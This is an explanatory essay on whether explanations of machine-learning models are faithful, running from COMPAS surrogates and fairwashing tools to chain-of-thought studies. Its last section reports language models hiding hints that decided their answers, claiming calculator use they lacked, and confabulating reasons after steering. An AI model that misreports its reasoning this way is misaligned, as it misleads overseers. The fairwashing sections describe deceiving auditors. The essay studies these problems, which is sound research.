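Rudin objects that this regression is only a surrogate. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a formula may need race to imitate a score that doesn't use it. To get closer to the real formula, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age. They reasoned that these scores belonged to people with no previous record, for whom only age should matter. The lowest scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50, whereas the company's guide implied that they would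 fall in a straight line.

The researchers subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to the inputs improved the predictions only slightly. With one method, the typical error fell from 0.533 to 0.524. They therefore suggested that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, but acknowledged that nobody could verify this without the formula.

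Rudin and her colleagues blame ProPublica's result partly on the assumption that the score changes in a straight line with age. But the regression ProPublica published sorts defendants into three age bands, which does not assume a straight line. The bands do, however, treat a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. If the black defendants in the middle band were younger on average than the white defendants, some of the effect of age would look like an effect of race. ProPublica may therefore still have confused the two, though not quite in the way Rudin and her colleagues describe.

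ProPublica can reply that it was not trying to reconstruct the formula. *Machine Bias* said that race was not one of the questions, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the reporters wanted to know whether black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics. A regression is a reasonable way to answer that, however the software calculates its scores. But *Machine Bias* also claimed that the test had "isolated the effect of race", which invites the reading that Rudin attacks.

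ProPublica's most famous finding does not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company equivant rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a paper by criminologists, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show such bias.

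A higher rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of the black defendants who received one reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants. The ratings could be about equally reliable and still wrongly flag more black defendants, because 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. Which comparison matters more is a question about fairness, and neither shows what information the software used. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, although it would not use race.

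The company could settle much of this by running the program again with one answer changed. Even then, the answer to "Does COMPAS use race?" could depend on whether indirect influence counts. Changing a defendant's recorded race would presumably not change the score, since race is not an input. But the questionnaire asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. If that answer affects the score and tends to differ between black and white defendants, race could influence the score indirectly.

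### Lipton's comparison with people

Rudin's argument is about fitting one model to another. The main text of her paper does not draw on the psychology of rationalisation, and her argument would be just as strong if people always knew their own reasons. When she discusses how people explain themselves, she treats it as something to copy. Experts who classify a picture often point to the parts that matter and say why, and she wants image software to do the same.

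The comparison with rationalisation comes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton warned that developers who design explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. Lipton wrote that people already do this, since crediting admissions and hiring decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. Lipton's only source for this is a newspaper article about Harvard and Asian American applicants. Some experiments on biased hiring would have supported the point better.

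Lipton also describes a system in which this could happen without any intent to deceive. Its developers trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to explain the strategy in words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so it could repeat the kinds of reasons players give, whether or not they were true of the first model. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices.

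Rudin's and Lipton's arguments apply to different cases. The surrogate in the example is wrong because group and prior arrests are correlated. Nobody designed it to please anyone, and its explanation, "Because you are in group A", would embarrass a court that gave it. Lipton warns about the pressure to sound convincing, which could distort many kinds of explanation, including some that involve no surrogate.

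Lipton also does not reject explanations produced after the decision. They can be useful, and Lipton thinks that if people are interpretable at all, it is because they can give such explanations. Philosophers have since argued over how much the evidence of rationalisation in people should count against explanations of AI models.

### A rule short enough to remember

Rudin's remedy is to replace the black box with an inherently interpretable model, built under constraints that let people follow its actual calculation. For the Broward County data, she offers this list of rules, which a computer applies in order:

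1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS produced the list. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, explains how it works. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

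(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. The researchers set it at 0.005 for these data, so each rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. When they let the algorithm use race, none of the best lists included it.

In tests, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 54% of the time, so neither figure is impressive. The lists also had similar racial gaps in their error rates, so transparency alone does not make a model fair. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues caution against using these data as a benchmark without considering the complexities of criminal justice. Rudin and her co-authors wrote in 2020 that they were not recommending this list for use. Their point was that people can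 criticise it because they can see it. For example, the 2017 paper gives the second age range as 21 to 22, while Rudin gives it as 21 to 23. Anyone can spot this discrepancy in a four-line list, but a similar error in a secret formula could go unnoticed for years.

If the list flags a man of 30 because he has five prior offences, that is the operative reason for the prediction but may not be for his sentence, because a judge who sees the prediction can still be influenced by something else. Nor can a reader tell from the list why someone chose it over other equally accurate lists. Rudin welcomes having many good models, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But an official could also pick the one that is hardest on a group they dislike, and defend it with the same accuracy figures. Employers can do the same when they choose whether to favour education or experience.

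Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set", after the Japanese film, for the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The set contains every model f whose error E(f) satisfies E(f) ≤ E* + ε, where E* is the lowest error anyone has achieved and ε is a small margin. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This makes it reasonable to look for one, but does not guarantee that one exists.

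Rudin says in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), that she and her collaborators have since proved several results about when this happens. Noisy data make it hard to tell statistically whether a complex model is better than a simple one, so simple models can do as well. This seems to apply to crime prediction, because whether someone gets arrested depends on many events that no questionnaire could record.

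She also argues that understanding a model can make it more accurate. Early in her career she helped New York's power company predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she recalls that the company's engineers noticed that one model depended on the number of neutral cables, which made no sense to them. This led them to a flaw in the database. On a fixed set of data from the project, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, so correcting the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

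### Pictures and language

The case for simple models is strongest when each column of the data means something, such as a person's age or number of strokes. A single pixel means almost nothing on its own, and Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently do better than other methods on images, sound and text. Lipton had also pointed out that a simple kind of model, such as a list of rules, can be harder to understand than a small neural network if the list is very long. Lipton added that insisting on models doctors can follow might delay better care.

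Rudin replies that a neural network for images can be interpretable. Her group built one that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of earlier pictures. It might match the bird's head to a typical clay-colored sparrow's head, and it adds up such similarities to reach its answer. These comparisons are the model's actual calculation, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they replaced.

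That answers the complaint about surrogates, but only partly answers the one about giving too little information. The network learns its own measure of similarity, so someone looking at two matching patches of feathers cannot tell whether colour, texture or lighting made them match. The 2021 survey distinguishes between fully and partly interpretable models, and this network seems to be partly interpretable.

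Rudin's criticism of surrogates applies to language models too, but she cannot yet advise people to switch to an interpretable one that works as well. She used to think that interpretability was not worth the trouble for low-stakes uses, but told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that ChatGPT had changed her mind, because language models are harder to control if people don't understand them. In August 2026 she told AIhub that "we currently have no idea" how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. She still thinks black boxes are fine for some jobs, such as outlining organs in medical scans, where a person can correct the result.

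### What European law asks for

Rudin suggested that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would make organisations report how accurate an interpretable model would be. European law does neither, but its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them. Rudin complained that the regulation didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Lipton had already asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

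The EU's Court of Justice addressed much of this complaint in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed information suggesting that the customer's credit was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. This means the operative reasons, so an explanation based on features that the model never used should not satisfy the ruling. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula would not be enough because most people could not understand it. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator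 or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the example of 100 people, this would expose the false explanation, since changing someone's group would not change their result. Rudin considers such explanations inadequate for serious decisions, partly because there may be many changes to choose from and the company has to decide which to mention. But each explanation makes a definite claim that a regulator with access to the model can test. The ruling still allows companies to use black boxes, and customers without access to the model have to rely on someone else to check the explanations.

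The GDPR would not normally cover a tool like COMPAS, because a separate EU law governs how police and criminal justice authorities handle personal data. The EU's AI Act lists certain tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk. For most kinds of listed system, Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. It does not specify how faithful to the model the explanation must be.

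Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027, including the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it appears to be formally in force, but it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before the definition applies.

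## LaundryML: explanations that make an unfair model look fair

A company that has to explain a black box can usually choose among many surrogates, and some will make the model look better than it is. In *Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) built LaundryML, a program that searches for such surrogates. They imagine a group of people who complain that a model has treated them unfairly and demand an explanation. LaundryML writes short lists of rules that closely imitate the model's decisions about the group but look fairer. The company can then show an auditor whichever list suits it best.

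### Imitation with a second goal

LaundryML adapts CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's four-line list for predicting arrests. It trains on the black box's answers instead of the true outcomes, and searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × misclassification + β × unfairness + λ × K

- Misclassification is the share of cases in which the list and the black box disagree, or one minus fidelity.
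- Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction, |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|, where ŷ is the prediction and s marks the group.
- K is the number of rules, which λ penalises as in CORELS.
- β, between 0 and 1, sets how much looking fair counts against imitating the model. At 0, the program simply looks for a short, accurate imitation.

The researchers tried 12 combinations of β and λ on each of two datasets and generated 50 rule lists for each combination. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the black box, then picked the one with the highest fidelity. One dataset came from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. The other was ProPublica's Florida data on reoffending. Both black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

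| | Census incomes | Reoffending in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 32,561 | 6,167 |
| Groups compared | Men and women | White and Black defendants |
| Unfairness of the black box | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the chosen rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |

An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the census model but the least important in the rule list. In the Florida data, race fell from fifth in the model to thirteenth in the rule list.

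The census result is more worrying, because the Florida list mispredicts a quarter of the model's decisions, which the people complaining would probably notice. They could also pool their decisions and measure the model's gap themselves, without using any explanation. The lists would therefore mainly mislead an auditor who judged the model by its explanation alone. Such a gap doesn't prove discrimination, though, since the groups may differ in ways that matter to the prediction.

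LaundryML can also explain one decision at a time. The researchers took 2,634 women for whom the model had predicted a low income and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap of more than 0.05. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the model's answer and had no gap among those matches. The list had to agree with the model only about that one woman, and even "Predict a low income for everyone" would pass, so the result mostly shows how weak that requirement is.

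### New cases and other models

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether an explanation that a company tailors to one group of people also works for another, using four datasets, four kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. They found simple formulas that were less than half as unfair as the models they explained, with fidelity above 92% for the census data and above 81% for the Florida data. The formulas did about as well on people whose data the search had not used.

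The misleading explanations often worked for other models too. One explanation of a neural network trained on the census data had a fidelity of 95%, and it matched three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time. Some agreement is expected, because models trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions. A company could therefore update its model and keep its old misleading explanation.

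An explanation with high fidelity can therefore still mislead, so Aïvodji and colleagues propose estimating the risk from the whole range of possible explanations. An auditor sets a minimum fidelity and searches for the least unfair surrogate that meets it. The risk is high if that surrogate looks much fairer than the black box, and low if it is about as unfair. By this measure, the risk was higher for the census data than for the Florida data. The method estimates a company's opportunity to mislead, but cannot show whether the company has done so.

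### Where the errors fall

In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) found a way to detect some misleading surrogates by looking at which people's decisions they predict wrongly. Suppose a lender's model accepts 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and two surrogates each disagree with it in 20 of the 200 cases.

| | Black box | Honest surrogate | Flattering surrogate |
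|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Women accepted | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Gap | 20 points | 16 points | None |
| Fidelity | | 90% | 90% |

The honest surrogate gets a tenth of the acceptances and a tenth of the rejections wrong in each group. The flattering one rejects ten men the model accepted and accepts ten women the model rejected. Both have the same fidelity, but only the flattering surrogate makes opposite errors for men and women. The detector, FRAUD-Detect, measures how much the pattern of errors differs between groups and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

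The honest surrogate also unintentionally understates the gap, by four points. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect surrogate will shrink the gap if its errors are equally common in both groups. The threshold therefore has to allow for innocent errors, and a company that knows about the test can use that allowance to hide part of the gap. For one model of the Florida data with a gap of 0.214, a loose threshold let through an explanation with no gap, while a stricter one kept the gap from falling below 0.107. The researchers call the detector robust, but even under the stricter threshold a company could have hidden half of the gap.

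Companies can also make explanation tools give misleading results. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision by sending the model artificial variations on a real case. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these variations and gives unbiased answers to them, while discriminating against real people. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a check called AXE, which avoids artificial cases and compares each person with similar people in the data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones in a replication of this attack. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one known attack. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) deals with companies that give auditors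 false answers. It compares those answers with a second source that should reflect the same model.

### True explanations, chosen for effect

An explanation can be true and still mislead. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A lender, Bob, tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but Bob doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. The EU's Court of Justice suggested explaining decisions by saying what would have changed them, as Bob does, and a regulator who tested his claim would find it correct.

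Bob has said he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible, so by his own rule he should have mentioned sex. To see whether an auditor could catch this, Hinns and colleagues ran a version of the case on the census data. Bob secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. Alice, now the auditor, had his stated procedure and could rerun it. Bob's explanations all followed his rule in the first ten cases, but eight broke it in the first 100.

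Checking more cases exposed Bob here, but he could have avoided this by choosing a different rule after seeing the explanations, much as employers can shift their hiring criteria to fit a candidate. Averages don't reliably expose him either, because the search for explanations is partly random. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. The researchers therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance rather than trying to detect cherry-picking later. An auditor with access to the model could also rerun it with the applicant's recorded sex changed, which would reveal what Bob was hiding.

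### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends them to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of drawing saliency maps, the kind of explanation Rudin illustrated with a husky. They replaced a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers. If a map reflects what a network has learned, both changes should alter it.

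Maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the network's weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. After the researchers scrambled several layers, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map from a method called Integrated Gradients, although the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging such maps by eye.

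Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, the edge detector produced much the same explanation without access to the decision. The maps were convincing because it makes sense to identify a bird by its outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. Guided Backprop passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting feature attributions, treats such tests as necessary but not sufficient.

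Some recent methods still do badly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP, one of its own new methods, produced almost identical maps after the researchers randomised a network's last three layers (similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00). Whether a method passes can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map scored 0.963 out of 1 for similarity after randomisation, which looks like a clear failure by that measure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped with the original by only 10.9%, about what chance would give.

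Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of components, which researchers hope correspond to concepts. A language model then writes a description of each component, and a score measures how well the description predicts when the component is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that these scores were often similar for trained models and models with random weights. But components from random models tended to respond to one particular word or fragment, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety.

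Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the tool instead of the model. The partly randomised versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In artificial data whose true components were known, three of four designs found only 7% to 9% of them, although they reproduced the data fairly well. A good score therefore doesn't show that a tool has found what the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to human emotions.

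### Readers who explain the problem away

People can miss a flaw in a model even when the explanation they are given is faithful. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model of incomes in census data and a tool for explaining it. The researchers had deliberately changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people earning more than $50,000, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. The tool's charts showed the jump, but only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about it.

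One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate test on the ages, got the same answer and concluded, "All's good!" But that test used the same corrupted data, so it could not have exposed the error. The first participant was using an inherently interpretable model, the kind Rudin recommends. Such a model removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but its readers can still find reasons to dismiss a warning.

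In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made them less confident in the model, which suggests they didn't simply trust any chart. But they were no less confident in the explanations and rated the model just as ready for use. One participant who saw the false charts said that a high income "makes actual sense" for a married, college-educated white person with a full-time job. These features do go with higher incomes, so they could justify the prediction, but the rearranged chart was no evidence that they had produced it. This comes closest to human rationalisation, except that the participant was explaining a model's decision, not their own.

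### The comparison with people

A manager who rationalises a hiring decision both makes the choice and supplies the flattering reason, whereas in the AI cases the choice and the reason come from different sources.

| Case | Who selects the flattering account | Does anyone mislead knowingly? | Does checking many cases reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who favours men | The manager | Sometimes | Yes, if similar men and women get different results |
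| LaundryML | The company | Yes | Yes, if the auditor compares errors or decisions by group |
| Maps that ignore the network | Researchers and users who prefer clear pictures | No | No, because each new map looks sensible too |
| Data scientists who accept an odd result | The reader | No | Not if the new cases contain the same error |

The black box in LaundryML doesn't rationalise its decisions, because it doesn't explain them. A company that deliberately uses the program to make an unfair model look fair is closer to a lying manager than to one who sincerely believes a false reason. But an analyst could reach the same result innocently, by trying several surrogates and keeping the one that seemed most reasonable. The rule list would look the same either way, so an auditor would need records of how the analyst chose it.

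Checking many cases helps only if the check includes the right comparison. Comparing a saliency map with one from a network whose weights have been scrambled can expose a fault that a thousand more bird pictures would not. Outsiders need access to the model to make such a comparison, and the company that controls it may have a reason to refuse.

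## Language models that write reasons for an answer already fixed

The models that predicted incomes and arrests gave no reasons for their decisions, so somebody else had to supply them. A language model can write both the answer and the reasons. It often writes the reasons first, as step-by-step reasoning called a "chain of thought". Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length.

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the model also processes the question before it writes any reasoning. If that is enough to settle the answer, the reasoning may only lead up to an answer the model would have given anyway, much as a pupil who has copied an answer in a maths exam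 can still write working above it.

The first well-known evidence dates from 2023, when models were much weaker. Miles Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to bias models' answers, and found that the models' explanations did not reveal the source of the bias (described in Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short after each sentence to see what the model would then answer. They treated the reasoning as post hoc if later sentences no longer changed the answer. They also warned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, because a model might reach an answer by a sound argument in its internal calculations and then write out the same argument.

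### Carrying the one

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced which patterns activated which others. When the model added 36 and 59, two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

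When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had used the schoolbook method, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This was right about the 6 and the 9 but apparently wrong about the carrying. Anyone who had been to school could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about the model. The researchers think a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson thought much the same about people's explanations.

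The model gave that explanation after its answer, but the researchers also examined reasoning it wrote before answering. When one problem required the square root of 0.64, the model actually calculated it. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the tracing.

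In a third problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. It worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not change the result. The researchers chose these problems because they already suspected what they would find, so the study shows that both kinds of reasoning occur, but not how often.

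### Hints

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models more systematically in 2025. They added hints to test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran similar tests on models whose weights anyone can download, and counted mentions of the hint separately in the thinking and in the final answer.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its thinking | Mentioned it in its answer |
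|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

For three of these models, someone who read only the answer would almost never learn about the hint. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because two automatic scoring methods gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the study's responses. A model can also mention a hint without saying that the hint decided its answer.

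*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote in its thinking that it was guessing, then gave the user a seemingly well-reasoned argument for option C. A person who did this would be lying rather than confabulating, but we can't tell from the text alone whether anything in the model corresponds to an intention to deceive.

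### Opposite questions with the same answer

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the attempt they print, its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the attempt they print for this question, its stated reason was that the comparison makes no practical sense for places on different continents.

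The researchers put 4,834 such pairs of questions to 15 models and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
- It leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" on that type of question in general.
- Its mistakes went in the direction of the lean.

The lean affected the answers but did not appear among the reasons given, just as the position of the stockings affected shoppers' choices without appearing among their reasons. The evidence about a single decision is better here, because a model can repeat the same decision 200 times under the same conditions and a shopper can't.

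GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.5% of pairs unfaithful. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguity alone could account for the lowest rates. When they collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the unfaithful pairs no longer counted as unfaithful.

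The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls. Models sometimes gave a film one release date in answer to one question and a different date in answer to its opposite. If the model recalled the wrong date, the reasoning could be a faithful account of a mistake. But in 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts in both answers and argued differently, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean towards one answer inside models before the reasoning began, but they say they have not definitively established what caused what.

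*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that most models' step-by-step reasoning stayed very similar when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. GPT-4o was the exception. Reasoning that leads equally well to "yes" and "no" cannot fully explain either answer.

A model can also claim in its reasoning to have done work that it did not write down. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. The model found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. Its final answer was correct, but it ruled out every larger n by citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in its text.

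### Reading the answer in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside language models for an answer that existed before the models wrote their reasoning. They used five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism.

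Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, before the model had written any reasoning, the researchers recorded its internal state, which is a long list of numbers. They did this for 500 training questions and averaged the states that preceded each answer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that separates them:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question with internal state x, the classifier calculates the cosine of the angle between x and w. A higher value predicts "yes". The usual measure of success, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models.

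| Task | AUC, lowest and highest model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

On the first two tasks, the classifier predicted the answers almost perfectly and reasoning barely changed accuracy. On logical deduction, reasoning helped and the answers were much harder to predict, which suggests that the models worked them out as they wrote. Sport only partly fits this pattern, because reasoning helped almost as much there as on logical deduction, even though the classifier predicted the answers considerably better.

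The model may not yet have decided on an answer that the classifier can predict. The classifier may be detecting a property of the question that will lead to that answer, just as anyone who reads about an iPhone at Iwo Jima can predict what a sensible person will say before that person has started thinking. Cox and colleagues think the classifier picks up general concepts such as "implausible", and that such a concept can reasonably be called the model's early answer when it is enough to determine what the model will say.

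They also tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed. So the models had an answer early, but the written reasoning could still change it. Removing the reasoning rarely changed answers on logical deduction either, which counts against the view that the reasoning produced them. The test included only questions the models had answered correctly, which may have been the easier ones.

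### Changing the answer from inside

To find out whether the direction w affects answers, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's internal state at every step of the writing:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". These pushes often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than equally large pushes in an unrelated direction, especially in the two largest models.

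The reasoning often changed along with the answer. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, a push towards "yes" led one model to write that he is a basketball player. Another model first said that "telling on people" is inappropriate, but after a push it equated this with whistleblowing and called it commendable. The researchers knew why the answer had changed because they had caused the change, as in the experiment with the split-brain patient who chose the shovel.

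Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean false statements that support the conclusion. It was less common than their examples might suggest. They had another language model classify the reasoning behind reversed answers and published the results for a random sample of 200.

| Reasoning after a push reversed the answer | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| False statements that support the answer | 47 |
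| True statements that do not support it | 40 |
| False statements that do not support it either | 108 |
| Classified as sound | 5 |

More than half of the reasoning was both false and illogical, so the push may often have damaged the model's reasoning in general. In one of the 40 cases in the second row, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest." The written reasoning cannot have produced that answer. However, the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the final words directly without altering any earlier decision.

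### Deciding whether to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to use a software tool, such as one that looks up the weather. A classifier predicted the decision before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions.

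Pushing a model's internal state towards or away from using a tool reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest settings. Pushes in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. After a push towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control, and set the volume to 100.

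Two other language models compared the reasoning before and after each push. On one set of questions, their judgments matched in 58 cases where a push had made Qwen3-4B use a tool. In 53 of these, both judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the decision.

The model more often hesitated at length when it was pushed away from using a tool. In one case, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a suitable search tool. After the push, it wrote almost three times as much as before, questioned whether the tool needed the name of the state, and asked the user for more details. The question about the state was valid but weak, and it had not stopped the model from searching before the push.

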